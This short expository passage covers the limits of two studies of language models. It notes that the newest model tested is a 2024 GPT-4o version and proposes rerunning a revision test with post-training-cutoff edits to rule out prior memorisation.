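Neither study includes a model from 2026. The strongest model in either is the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and all eight models in the context-drift experiment have 13 billion parameters or fewer. That experiment requires models whose training data is public, which rules out most leading models. The original revision test requires only an article's history, so researchers could repeat it on current models. If they used edits made after a model's training data ends, the model could not have learned the edited passages in advance.
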